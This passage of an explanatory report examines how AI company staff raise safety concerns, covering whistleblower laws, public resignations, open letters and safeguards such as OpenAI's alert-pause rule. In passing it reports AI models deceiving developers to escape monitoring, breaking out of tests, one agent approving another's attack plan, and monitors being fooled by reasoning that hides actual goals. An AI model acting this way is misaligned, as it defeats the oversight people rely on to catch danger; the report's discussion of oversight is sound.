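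This leaves the employee to judge whether the process has failed, and she could be wrong. Mowshowitz, who supported the first three requests, thought the fourth went too far, partly for this reason. But Achiam's narrower version would be of little use to the evaluation engineer, whose only evidence is a confidential log, and Saunders's 30 days would be too slow for someone with four days until a launch.

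Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed with Achiam about the meetings. She said colleagues there had invited her into launch discussions because they trusted her to be reasonable, even though they knew her ethical concerns could delay or stop a release. Her experience shows that staff who might block a launch can keep their influence, but she was describing internal objections, not public disclosures.

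A government body that could receive secrets in confidence would settle much of this dispute. The engineer could show it her log without exposing anything to hackers or competitors. This would work only if the law protected her for doing so.

### Dangers that break no law

Much American whistleblower law protects people who report lawbreaking, but many of the dangers that worry AI researchers break no law. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who represented Kokotajlo and ten other OpenAI employees without charge, made this argument in 2024, as did the signatories of the letter. California's main whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects a report only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that it discloses a violation of a law or regulation.

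In 2024 no statute prohibited a company from releasing a model that had failed 3 of 40 hacking tests, so section 1102.5 would probably not have helped the engineer if she had reported the result to the state and then lost her job.

Legislators can close this gap by protecting people who report a serious danger even if nobody has broken a law. They can also make more of the dangerous conduct illegal, so that existing whistleblower laws apply. California has done both to some extent.

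### California's SB 53

California enacted Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties.

The whistleblower chapter protects only "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include deaths caused by a loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A covered employee may report a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a "catastrophic risk". That is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious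 injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

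The employee needs only reasonable cause for her belief, so she is protected even if she is wrong. She may also report violations of SB 53's transparency rules, which require large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had noted that a company could break its own safety policy without breaking any law, but this is no longer true for large developers in California.

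A covered employee may take either kind of report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. The company may not retaliate against her or use a contract to stop her from reporting. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors who are not accused of wrongdoing.

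The list does not include journalists or outside safety groups, so SB 53 would not have banned the promise OpenAI asked Kokotajlo to make, at least where that promise covered public criticism.

In court, the employee must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. This could matter a great deal in disputes like those over the OpenAI dismissals, where employer and employee give different reasons and the employer holds most of the documents. A judge deciding whether to temporarily block a dismissal must also consider the chilling effect on other covered employees.

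### Europe and the bill in Congress

The European Union's whistleblower directive, adopted in 2019, has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026. Member states apply it through their national laws. It protects employees, former employees, self-employed contractors and the staff of suppliers if they have reasonable grounds to believe their reports are true.

The directive still covers only reports of actual or reasonably suspected breaches of EU law. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger can be a breach. People may report inside the company or go straight to the authorities. Unlike SB 53, the directive also protects people who go public in limited circumstances, such as when the public is in imminent danger or the authorities have failed to act in time.

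The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would protect people who report a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They would not have to show that the company broke a law or that the danger could cause 50 casualties. The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report to regulators, the attorney general, Congress or a superior at work. Someone who won a case would get their job back and double their lost pay, and no employment contract could waive these rights.

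The bill is not law. Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced it in May 2025, and 22 groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, later backed it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Legisletter's *S. 1792* showed it still in committee in June 2026. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

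### Three people who saw the log

Suppose three people at a large AI developer in California know about the failures and learn that the company will launch on Tuesday without investigating them. One is the evaluation engineer. Another is a product engineer who builds the model's software tools and found the log on a shared drive. The third is a self-employed tester whom the company pays by the hour.

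| | California law now | EU rules, if they worked there | Federal bill, if it passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety evaluator** | May report a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53 | May report a breach of the AI Act | May report a serious danger or a breach of federal law |
| **Product engineer** | May report a breach of SB 53 or another law, but probably not a danger alone | Same | Same |
| **Contractor** | Probably has no protection against losing the work | Same | Same |

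SB 53 was written for people like the evaluator, but it may not cover her report. The flaw in the earlier example would allow $50 million of damage, well below the legal threshold of $1 billion. The model also attacked because a user asked it to, so a court might decide that a human was overseeing the model. Unless she has reason to expect something much worse, she probably can't rely on the danger alone for legal protection.

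She is much better protected if the company's published framework requires staff to investigate such failures before a release. Launching without an investigation would then break the law, and she could report it to her manager or the attorney general. SB 53 would not protect her if she instead sent the log to her friend at an outside safety organisation, even if the friend was best able to understand it.

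The product engineer's job probably doesn't make him a covered employee, though a court might disagree if he builds safeguards as part of his work. Section 1102.5 still protects him if he reports a breach of the framework to the government or to a superior. But if he discovered that the model could escape its developer's control and the company had broken no rule, he would have less protection than the evaluator for reporting a much greater danger.

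The contractor is the most exposed. SB 53 and section 1102.5 protect employees, so she would first have to persuade a court that she was an employee. A 2016 federal trade-secrets law allows her to disclose a secret in confidence to a government official in order to report suspected lawbreaking. This would protect her from a trade-secrets lawsuit, but the company could still stop giving her work. Under the directive or the federal bill, she would have much the same rights as the other two.

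### Poor reviews and lost influence

The engineer in the first example kept her job but lost a little standing. The EU directive deals with such losses most directly, listing negative performance assessments, withheld promotions and ostracism as forbidden retaliation. The federal bill would forbid employers to discriminate "in any other manner" in the terms of someone's work. SB 53 bans retaliation without defining it, and American courts generally disregard harms they consider trivial.

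Read literally, the California test could still cover an implicit penalty. Suppose an employee makes a report that SB 53 protects, the report delays a launch, and the delay lowers her performance rating. The report has then contributed to the rating. The company would reply that it marked down everyone who missed the date. But it would have to show that she would have received the same rating without making the report, and without the report there would have been no delay. A court might nevertheless hold that an employer who applies the same target to everyone isn't retaliating.

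Proving that speaking up led to a lost promotion is even harder. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company promotes 50 of every 100 suitable engineers who keep quiet but only 30 of every 100 who raise concerns, and that raising a concern never helps anyone get promoted. Of the 70 outspoken engineers who miss out, 50 would have missed out anyway and 20 lost a promotion because they spoke up. The chance that any one of the 70 was penalised is therefore 20 in 70, or about 29%. If each had to prove that she would probably have been promoted had she kept quiet, all 70 would lose if these figures were their only evidence, including the 20 who were penalised.

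SB 53's burden of proof could change that result. If an engineer showed that her report played some part in the decision, the company would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that she would have missed the promotion anyway. On the same figures, the probability of that is only 71%, which may well be too low to meet the standard. But she would first have to show that her report played a part, and she is unlikely to have her colleagues' promotion files or know what the committee discussed.

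Some penalties leave even less evidence to put before a court. Barnes thought AI companies' informal powers were among the main things discouraging criticism from researchers. Her examples included a company becoming "a bit less excited to collaborate on research" with a critic, or enforcing confidentiality rules more strictly against that person than against others. Uneven enforcement might produce records that a lawyer could compare, but a loss of enthusiasm probably would not. It would also be hard for a court to remedy, because a judge who restored an engineer's salary could hardly order her colleagues to ask for her opinion.

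## Resignation and open dissent

An employee whose manager ignores her and whom the law barely protects can still resign. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation people belong to or buy from gets worse, they can leave (exit) or complain in the hope of improving it (voice). Loyalty is an attachment that makes people slower to leave, which gives them more reason to complain.

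Many AI researchers can leave easily because other companies want to hire them. In Hirschman's theory, this could make their concerns harder to ignore, or it could lead the people most likely to raise concerns to leave.

### What happens when leaving is easy

A threat to resign works only if the employer believes it and would mind the loss. In the earlier example, the engineer's week-long check would delay the launch by three days and cost $3 million. If replacing her would cost $500,000, the company saves money by letting her go, even if it is certain she means it. But if losing a famous researcher would cost $20 million, the company should give way if it thinks there is more than a 15% chance he would leave.

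Less famous staff can get the same power by acting together. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, about 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) recounts that Altman returned five days after his removal, under pressure from employees and investors. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that three board members who focused on the dangers of advanced AI lost their seats. A threat of mass exit can therefore influence an AI company's decisions within days, though these employees were defending their chief executive and not asking anyone to slow down.

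Hirschman also described how exit can weaken voice. Nigeria's state railway stayed bad even though lorries competed with it. He suggested that the customers who would have complained loudest had switched to lorries, and the railway could keep running without their money.

The same could happen to a safety team. Suppose its ten members all see a doubtful test result. Four are very worried about AI, and each would report such a result half the time. The other six would each report it 10% of the time. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them reports it falls as the worried members leave:

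| Worried members who have left | Chance that anyone reports the result |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 1 | 93% |
| 2 | 87% |
| 3 | 73% |
| 4 | 47% |

The first person to leave can correctly think that the team will manage almost as well without her. That is no longer true when the fourth is deciding whether to leave, but by then she may be lonely and tired of losing arguments. Replacing all four with people like the other six would raise the chance only to 65%.

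### OpenAI's safety staff in 2024

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, voiced his concerns before leaving the company. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that he had long been at odds with the company's leaders over its main priorities, according to Nolan. He also said that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed on X that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

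By his own account, Leike was a senior employee who spoke up and did not get his way. He doesn't suggest that he was afraid to speak, and he had far more access to OpenAI's leaders than an engineer on an evaluation team would. But junior colleagues who saw him lose the argument might reasonably have concluded that they would lose it too.

Others left that year. Kokotajlo, who had resigned in April, told Goldman in August that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work. He said only about 16 remained. "It's not been like a coordinated thing," he added. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up."

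Nearly half the group of 30 left. If normal turnover over the same period were 15%, an invented but plausible figure, only four or five would have gone. However, the count is one former employee's estimate and depends on whose work he considered AGI safety. Some who stayed had moved to other teams where they could continue similar projects. Kokotajlo also said he couldn't speak for everyone's reasons, though he suspected that many shared his view that OpenAI was close to building AGI and not ready for it.

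He said that people at OpenAI who were trying to publish research on the risks of AGI felt discouraged, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. He also warned the remaining staff about groupthink, because what seems reasonable inside a company is "shaped by what the majority thinks". If he was right, each dissenter's departure made the next objection seem a little less reasonable to those who stayed. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was proud of its record on safety and agreed that "rigorous debate" about the risks was crucial.

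Steven Adler left OpenAI later in 2024, after four years at the company, where he had led safety work on product launches. He announced his departure in January 2025 and called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble, with huge downside", according to Nolan. He complained mainly about competition, writing that even a company that wanted to be responsible could find others cutting corners to catch up, which "pushes all to speed up". On the day he posted this, Altman said OpenAI would bring forward some releases in response to a strong new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Adler's statement supports the idea that competition determines how fast companies move, but he did not say that anyone had stopped him from raising a concern.

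### Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he resigned and wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

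Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, pointed out that the researcher had not called the companies' safety work fake. The researcher thought it was inadequate for the pressure they were under. The next day he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

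On 5 October he testified to the New York City Council alongside other former employees of leading AI companies. WGAU's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) quotes him as saying the companies had "a startup mindset: Move fast, break things, fix them later". He had worked at two of them, so this is a first-hand description of a culture of speed, but it is hard to reconcile with what he told Axios. He may have been thinking mostly of OpenAI, where he had spent much longer, or of how fast both companies were building rather than how they handled warnings. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, or six weeks according to some critics, and was not on a safety team, so he may have seen little of how Anthropic decides whether a model is ready.

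Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta told the same hearing that they were intensely focused on safety, and they were open to some of the council's suggestions. *I Agree With Jacob*, a personal blog by paddo (2026), reports that Anthropic had earlier responded to the resignation by telling CBS that it had some of the industry's strongest safeguards, and that OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets. Five days after Coxon resigned, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." But Coxon thought a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary, whereas Amodei wanted to slow progress without halting it.

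### Staff who stayed and spoke

Some of Coxon's colleagues agreed with him in public and kept working at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks, another research lead there, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

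This is hard to reconcile with the simple claim that a culture of speed keeps all staff from speaking up. Hubinger criticised his employer's readiness on the most important question it faces, under his own name and to a very large audience. The chief executive then mostly sided with Coxon, which gave other staff good reason to think that such remarks were safe.

Hubinger's position is close to what Hirschman meant by loyalty. Hirschman noticed that people may stay in an organisation that worries them because they think it would behave even worse without them. Staying is more tempting when the organisation could harm everyone, since leaving gives no protection. A customer who switches from rail to lorries no longer suffers from late trains, but Coxon is as exposed to a dangerous AI model as he was before he resigned. The reasoning for staying can be right, but it can also keep someone there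 indefinitely, because their presence seems more necessary as things get worse.

Coxon thought whole companies reasoned this way. In his view, people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed that "no one else will act responsibly", so they had to build the technology first. If so, a leader who fears AI might be no more willing to delay a launch, because he could see any delay as giving more time to someone more careless.

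### Pacing the Frontier

Six weeks before he resigned, Coxon took part in the largest display of open concern. On 28 July, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement about AI that can automate AI research. They warned that progress might outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

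The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatures. By 2 August it had 1,324, according to the software developer Willison (2026). The number of signatures from OpenAI also grew, from 330 on that first list to the 394 that Korbak and colleagues reported in October.

The signatories included Amodei, several of Anthropic's other founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. Goldman's article named ten people who had left OpenAI in 2024, including Leike and his former co-leader Ilya Sutskever, and at least five of the ten signed. Leike and two others were by then at Anthropic. The departures left fewer people to raise concerns inside OpenAI, but some of those who left still raised them from elsewhere in the industry.

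Signing took little courage for most people, since their bosses had signed too. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, chose to be anonymous. They may have feared their employers, but they may equally have wanted to avoid attention from strangers online or visa problems.

The wording also made the statement easy to sign. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post on his blog thezvi, Mowshowitz praised it for letting people join whether or not they thought a slowdown was already necessary. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks advanced AI will probably destroy civilisation, complained in the same post that the statement was "softpedaling". Both were describing the same compromise, in which a vague statement attracts more signatures but each one reveals less about what the signer believes.

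The comments some signatories added are more revealing. Micah Carroll, who worked at OpenAI on preparing for misbehaving models, wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". His colleague Leo Gao described "a deadly race". Both men wrote under their own names and were not repeating company policy.

### Why a signature differs from a warning

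The evaluation engineer could have signed the statement in July and still kept quiet about the three failures she had found on the Friday before a launch. The statement is a request for a government to prepare for a future, industry-wide problem. It names no product, so nobody misses a deadline because of it. But her report would go to one tired manager four days before his team's main goal was due, and he would know she had caused the delay.

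She would also be alone. In the earlier calculation, she stayed silent when she put the chance of a penalty at 10%. That chance must be close to zero for someone who signs a statement alongside her chief executive. Hundreds of signatures are therefore good evidence of what AI staff believe, but much weaker evidence of how many would take a risk to act on it.

The statement supports part of the argument about speed. More than a thousand insiders, including some who set the launch dates, signed it and agreed that each company is "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

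A letter from February 2026 was a harder test of open dissent, because its signatories were trying to influence a deal that their own companies might want. More than 200 employees of Google and OpenAI backed Anthropic's refusal to let the US military use its AI for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). They wrote that the Pentagon was negotiating with their employers to get what Anthropic had refused. The number of signatories later rose to nearly a thousand, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The letter shows that many staff will oppose a commercial decision in public, but they were disputing a policy alongside hundreds of allies, while the engineer has a technical doubt that only she knows about.

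The statements could still help an engineer indirectly. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now at Thinking Machines, said he signed partly to establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. If an engineer has seen her chief executive's name on the list, she at least knows that he won't think her strange for worrying about AI, though she still doesn't know how her manager will react to a specific concern.

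### Who resigns in public

Public resignations are a poor sample of staff opinion because they come only from people who are worried enough to leave and can afford to. Those people must also be willing to explain themselves in public and not be bound by an exit agreement like the one OpenAI used until 2024.

These filters can reverse a comparison between two companies. The figures here are invented:

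| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously worried staff | 100 | 400 |
| Share of them who resign in a year | 10% | 5% |
| Share of those who explain why in public | 30% | 5% |
| Public resignations over safety | 3 | 1 |

Company B has four times as many worried employees as Company A but a third as many public resignations, so an outsider who counted resignations would think that fewer of its employees were worried.

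Resignations also differ greatly in how much attention they get. By paddo's count, Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days, compared with about 6 million for Leike's and about 1 million for the resignation of Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. Yet Leike had run a major safety team and had much more to say about how a company treats one. Paddo thought Coxon's post spread because current staff confirmed it. The post was also well timed, since both companies had disclosed that summer that their models had broken out of tests.

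People who have just given up a well-paid job may also need to believe that leaving was necessary, which can bias their view of their old employer. People who stay may have the opposite bias. Coxon's main claims were more credible because Hubinger and Marks, who had chosen to stay, agreed with them. But the two confirmed only how dangerous Anthropic's staff think AI is, not that Anthropic ignores or punishes warnings.

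### Comparing the companies

OpenAI has had the most public departures over safety, and the most detailed complaints. This may be partly because it was the first of these companies to become famous. Its critics could also move to Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. And until October 2026 OpenAI may have been fairly open internally, as the three researchers it dismissed that month said.

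The evidence of open dissent by current employees is strongest at Anthropic. Its staff were also the most likely to sign *Pacing the Frontier*. On the first day, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI division, DeepMind, according to figures from the researcher Andrew Trask that thezvi reproduced. The percentages are rough because the staff numbers came from LinkedIn.

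These percentages don't measure how free employees are to speak. Anthropic recruits people who worry about AI, and its chief executive had signed the statement. Roughly nine in ten of its employees still didn't sign, and they may have disagreed, been busy or never seen it. Anthropic's staff have shown that they can say AI is dangerous, which is close to the company's own position. There is less public evidence of what happens to an employee there who says that a particular model should not launch next week.

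Less is known about xAI, now part of SpaceXAI, than about the other companies. Thezvi called it the only company conspicuously missing from the early signatures. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) reports that xAI answered a subpoena from the New York City Council, but that a spokesperson for the council's speaker expected it not to send anyone to the October hearing. xAI's staff may not share the worry, or may not have received the statement. They may also have been afraid to sign, although Musk himself said in September that AI development needed to slow down. Kim's lawsuit alleges that a manager fired him for pressing for safety tests, which is a reason not to assume that staff are content because few complain.

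## Safeguards that make concerns easier to raise, and how to test them

Staff at Anthropic can evidently write in public that AI might kill everyone. The evaluation engineer has a more modest need for a way to delay Tuesday's launch by a week without being blamed, or at least to show the three failures she found to someone who can decide what to do. Carmakers, airlines and hospitals have faced similar problems, and AI companies have started to copy some of their solutions. Each solution addresses only some of the reasons staff stay silent.

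### The right to stop the line

On a Toyota assembly line, a worker who notices a fault pulls a cord. A light comes on and the team leader walks over. The car keeps moving until it reaches the end of that worker's station, usually within about a minute. If the team leader hasn't dealt with the problem by then, the line stops.

The cord gives workers stop authority, a named person's recognised right to halt work without first getting agreement. Pulling the cord is part of the job, which counters the implicit penalty for raising concerns. Workers need only a suspicion to pull it, so it also overrides the unwritten rule against raising a problem without solid data.

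Toyota and General Motors tried the cord on a difficult workforce in 1984, when they jointly reopened a GM factory in Fremont, California. Most of the staff had worked there before it closed, when it was notorious for poor quality. John Shook, who worked for Toyota on the project, later wrote that the plant's quality went from GM's worst to its best within a year. But Toyota also retrained the workers, organised them into small teams and tried hard to avoid layoffs, so nobody can say how much the cord contributed. GM struggled to reproduce the results at its other plants.

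A cord is useless if workers expect trouble for pulling it. It also suits faults that a team leader can fix in a minute, whereas the engineer's check would take a week and the delay would cost $3 million. Few companies would let every employee impose such a delay alone. A more realistic version would let one person, such as the evaluation lead, block a launch by refusing to sign off on it. After its fatal crash, Uber gave every employee in its self-driving unit a weaker power, the right to request a halt.

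### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI adopted a rule that works much like Toyota's cord. Its monitoring software pages researchers and security engineers when a model appears to misbehave during training or testing. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects them to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The software should issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting the activity, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), so a dangerous run could continue for up to an hour after detection.

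The rule reverses the burden of proof that seems to have applied to the hacking test on 27 June. A test with a severe alert now stops unless somebody makes a case for continuing. Suppose, for illustration, that proving something means being at least 90% sure of it:

| Chance that the danger is real | If staff must prove danger | If staff must prove a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Continue | Continue |
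| 30% | Continue | Pause |
| 70% | Continue | Pause |
| 95% | Pause | Pause |

A responder who pauses a run is also following an instruction, so colleagues have less reason to hold the delay against her.

Some of these pauses would be needless. For example, if OpenAI had 100 severe alerts in a year, 5 of them real, and responders could clear 75 of the 95 false ones within half an hour, it would pause work 25 times, 20 of them needlessly. If each needless pause cost $100,000, OpenAI would pay $2 million to stop five real dangers, or $400,000 each. That would be cheap compared with another Hugging Face attack, but a team that lost a day's work to a false alarm might not think the pause was worthwhile.

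After a dozen false alarms, responders may dismiss alerts with little evidence. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify how sure responders must be before dismissing an alert, or what counts as a false alarm. Someone could have called even the June alert a false alarm, because it came from a hacking test.

Software can also do a lot in half an hour. During the attack, one AI agent approved another's plan and gave it six minutes to act. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe cases to trigger a fully automatic shutdown. The monitoring relies heavily on models' written reasoning, which Fortune noted does not always reflect their actual goals.

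The rule covers alerts from software, not concerns from staff. If the engineer reports her three failures to her manager, nobody has a deadline for disproving them.

### Reports that nobody can punish

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

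The US government responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send accounts of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which cannot punish them, rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can. NASA's analysts may phone the sender for details. They then remove anything that could identify the sender, look for patterns and send out warnings.

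If the FAA learns of an unintentional violation from another source, it will also normally waive the penalty if the person responsible reported it to NASA within ten days. The waiver excludes crimes, accidents and people with another violation in the previous five years.

The system has collected more than two million reports, which is good evidence that people will describe their own mistakes when they trust the recipient. It is harder to show how many accidents the system has prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved over the same decades.

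An AI version would face two difficulties. First, pilots mainly fear losing their licences, which the government can promise not to take, but no regulator can protect an engineer from the disappointing performance review she fears. Second, there are so few leading AI companies that a useful description of a model's behaviour might reveal which company built it, and perhaps which team tested it.

The waiver for honest mistakes reflects a wider idea called just culture, which the psychologist James Reason and the engineer and lawyer David Marx helped to popularise. Organisations that adopt it support staff who make honest errors, coach those who have drifted into risky habits, and discipline those who knowingly take unjustifiable risks.

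A just culture deals with the fear of blame and, to some extent, with loyalty. The engineer found the failures because she accidentally left the model connected to its software tools, so reporting them means admitting her own mistake and may also get the author of the scoring script into trouble. If she knew neither of them would suffer for an honest error, both obstacles would shrink.

In 2001 Denmark required air traffic controllers to report incidents. It kept the reports confidential and did not punish those who made them, except in cases of gross negligence and the like. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The new duty to report must explain some of the increase, and the increase does not prove that flying became safer. But it suggests that the earlier figure was a poor measure of how often things went wrong.

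The hard part is deciding which conduct was reckless, because a decision that seemed ordinary at the time can look inexcusable after an accident. Staff will trust that judgment only if they trust the person who makes it, and at most companies that person is a manager with a stake in the outcome.

### Anonymous channels and the board

An anonymous channel protects against most penalties, because a manager can't penalise an employee he can't identify. It does less to encourage an employee who thinks reporting is pointless. It also works badly when few people know about the problem. For example, if only one engineer reran a test, her manager would know who sent an anonymous report about it.

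OpenAI (2026) says its anonymous reporting service, the Integrity Line, has existed since April 2024. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the company aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally provides an update within 30 days. The policy gives no deadlines for AI safety concerns.

OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussions first. If that doesn't work, they can go to the compliance team at any time, openly or anonymously. The team consults experts and may pass the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. This review checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. According to OpenAI's policy, it is "not considered a formal investigation".

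That suits the evaluation engineer fairly well, since she mainly wants someone senior to see the log. But with four days left, the model could be on sale before the compliance team replied. The policy also bans subtle forms of retaliation, such as deliberately isolating someone, but exempts "honest feedback or performance management", which is the form an implicit penalty usually takes.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people inside AI companies, had criticised an earlier version of OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the new version the most comprehensive at any leading AI company and judged that OpenAI had wholly or partly followed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. But it found no way to appeal, little information about how independent the compliance team is, and no commitment to measure whether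 the system works. It also warned that a company's promise not to retaliate may not be legally enforceable.

Anthropic's published policy is narrower. According to AIWI, it covers suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, and an outside firm, NAVEX, supplies the tool for anonymous reports. Anthropic covers other misconduct in policies it has not published. The engineer could therefore be unsure whether three odd test results amount to a breach. Two features may help her. Anthropic has added a way to make informal enquiries about possible breaches, and it told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies, that its whistleblowing policy also covers credible safety concerns when no specific rule has been broken.

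Less is public about xAI. In its safety framework, the company promises whistleblower protection to staff who tell government agencies about imminent threats to the public. In survey answers published in the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI said it had a whistleblowing policy but had not made it public. California law now requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel, so any promise by xAI to provide one would partly restate a legal duty. Outsiders can't check how the channel works, and Kim's lawsuit alleges that a manager at xAI punished an engineer who had raised his concerns openly.

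A direct line to the board is meant for cases where a manager will not pass on a warning. It might have helped before the Challenger launch, when the officials who made the final decision never heard about the engineers' objection. But directors work part-time and learn most of what they know about the company from the executives they oversee. Staff may also doubt that the line is safe to use, particularly at OpenAI, where Aschenbrenner says he was reprimanded for writing to the board.

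Employees also have to know that a channel exists. *Call on AI Companies*, a campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, drew on interviews with current and former staff at leading AI companies. Many interviewees did not know about, understand or trust their employer's reporting system.

### Why more reports can be a good sign

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) tested whether many internal complaints are a sign of a badly run company. It used nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies, covering matters such as accounting, harassment, theft and workplace safety.

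The two accounting researchers measured how actively each company's staff used its system, then looked at what happened to the company later. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) gives their results from an earlier version with just over 900 companies. An increase of one standard deviation in use went with:

| | Following year | Following three years |
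|---|---|---|
| Significant lawsuits against the company | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
| Total cost of settlements | 8.9% lower | 20.4% lower |

Companies with more internal reports did not face more lawsuits, which suggests that the number of reports doesn't simply reflect how much is going wrong. Stubben and Welch concluded that reports give managers a chance to fix problems before they reach a court. They found no sign that active internal reporting systems led to more complaints to regulators.

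Suppose one company has 50 serious problems and staff report 10% of them, while another has 40 and staff report half. The first receives 5 reports and the second receives 20. Managers at the first company don't know about 45 problems, compared with 20 at the second, but the second looks four times worse by number of reports.

Some executives nevertheless told the researchers that their goal was to have no reports. The researchers pointed out in an article republished by NAVEX (2018) that a company can easily achieve this by not telling employees about the system or by making them uncomfortable using it.

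The study can't prove that reporting prevents lawsuits. Companies that used their systems more were also older and more profitable, and good managers might both encourage reports and avoid legal trouble for other reasons. Lawsuits are also a poor measure of the harms that worry AI researchers. The engineer's concern may turn out to be a broken script, unlike a theft, which has already happened when an employee reports it and which everyone agrees is wrong.

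### Training staff or changing their managers

Companies that want people to speak up often send them on a course. Raemer and colleagues (2016) tested a workshop on speaking up with 71 practising anaesthetists. Half of them, chosen at random, attended it before a simulated operation in which they had reason to challenge colleagues, and the rest attended it afterwards. The workshop made no significant difference to how they behaved in the simulation.

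Changing the boss's behaviour had a much larger effect in another experiment. Barzallo Salazar and colleagues (2014) had 55 medical students assist a surgeon in a simulated operation. The surgeon encouraged some students, chosen at random, to speak up and discouraged the others, and later made a staged mistake. Of the encouraged students, 82% spoke up, compared with 30% of the others.

These results agree with Park's finding about managers' reactions to bad news, and both teams observed what people did instead of asking what they would do. But the surgery experiment had no neutral group, so discouragement may account for most of the gap. The students had also just met the surgeon, whereas the engineer has watched her manager react to bad news for years and may not believe a sudden invitation to be frank.

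Evidence from real workplaces is weaker. O'Donovan and McAuliffe (2020) reviewed attempts to improve psychological safety and speaking up in health care and found mixed results, and many of the studies relied on self-reports. A company could still learn from the two simulations and focus less on teaching junior staff to be brave and more on how managers respond to them.

### Outside evaluators

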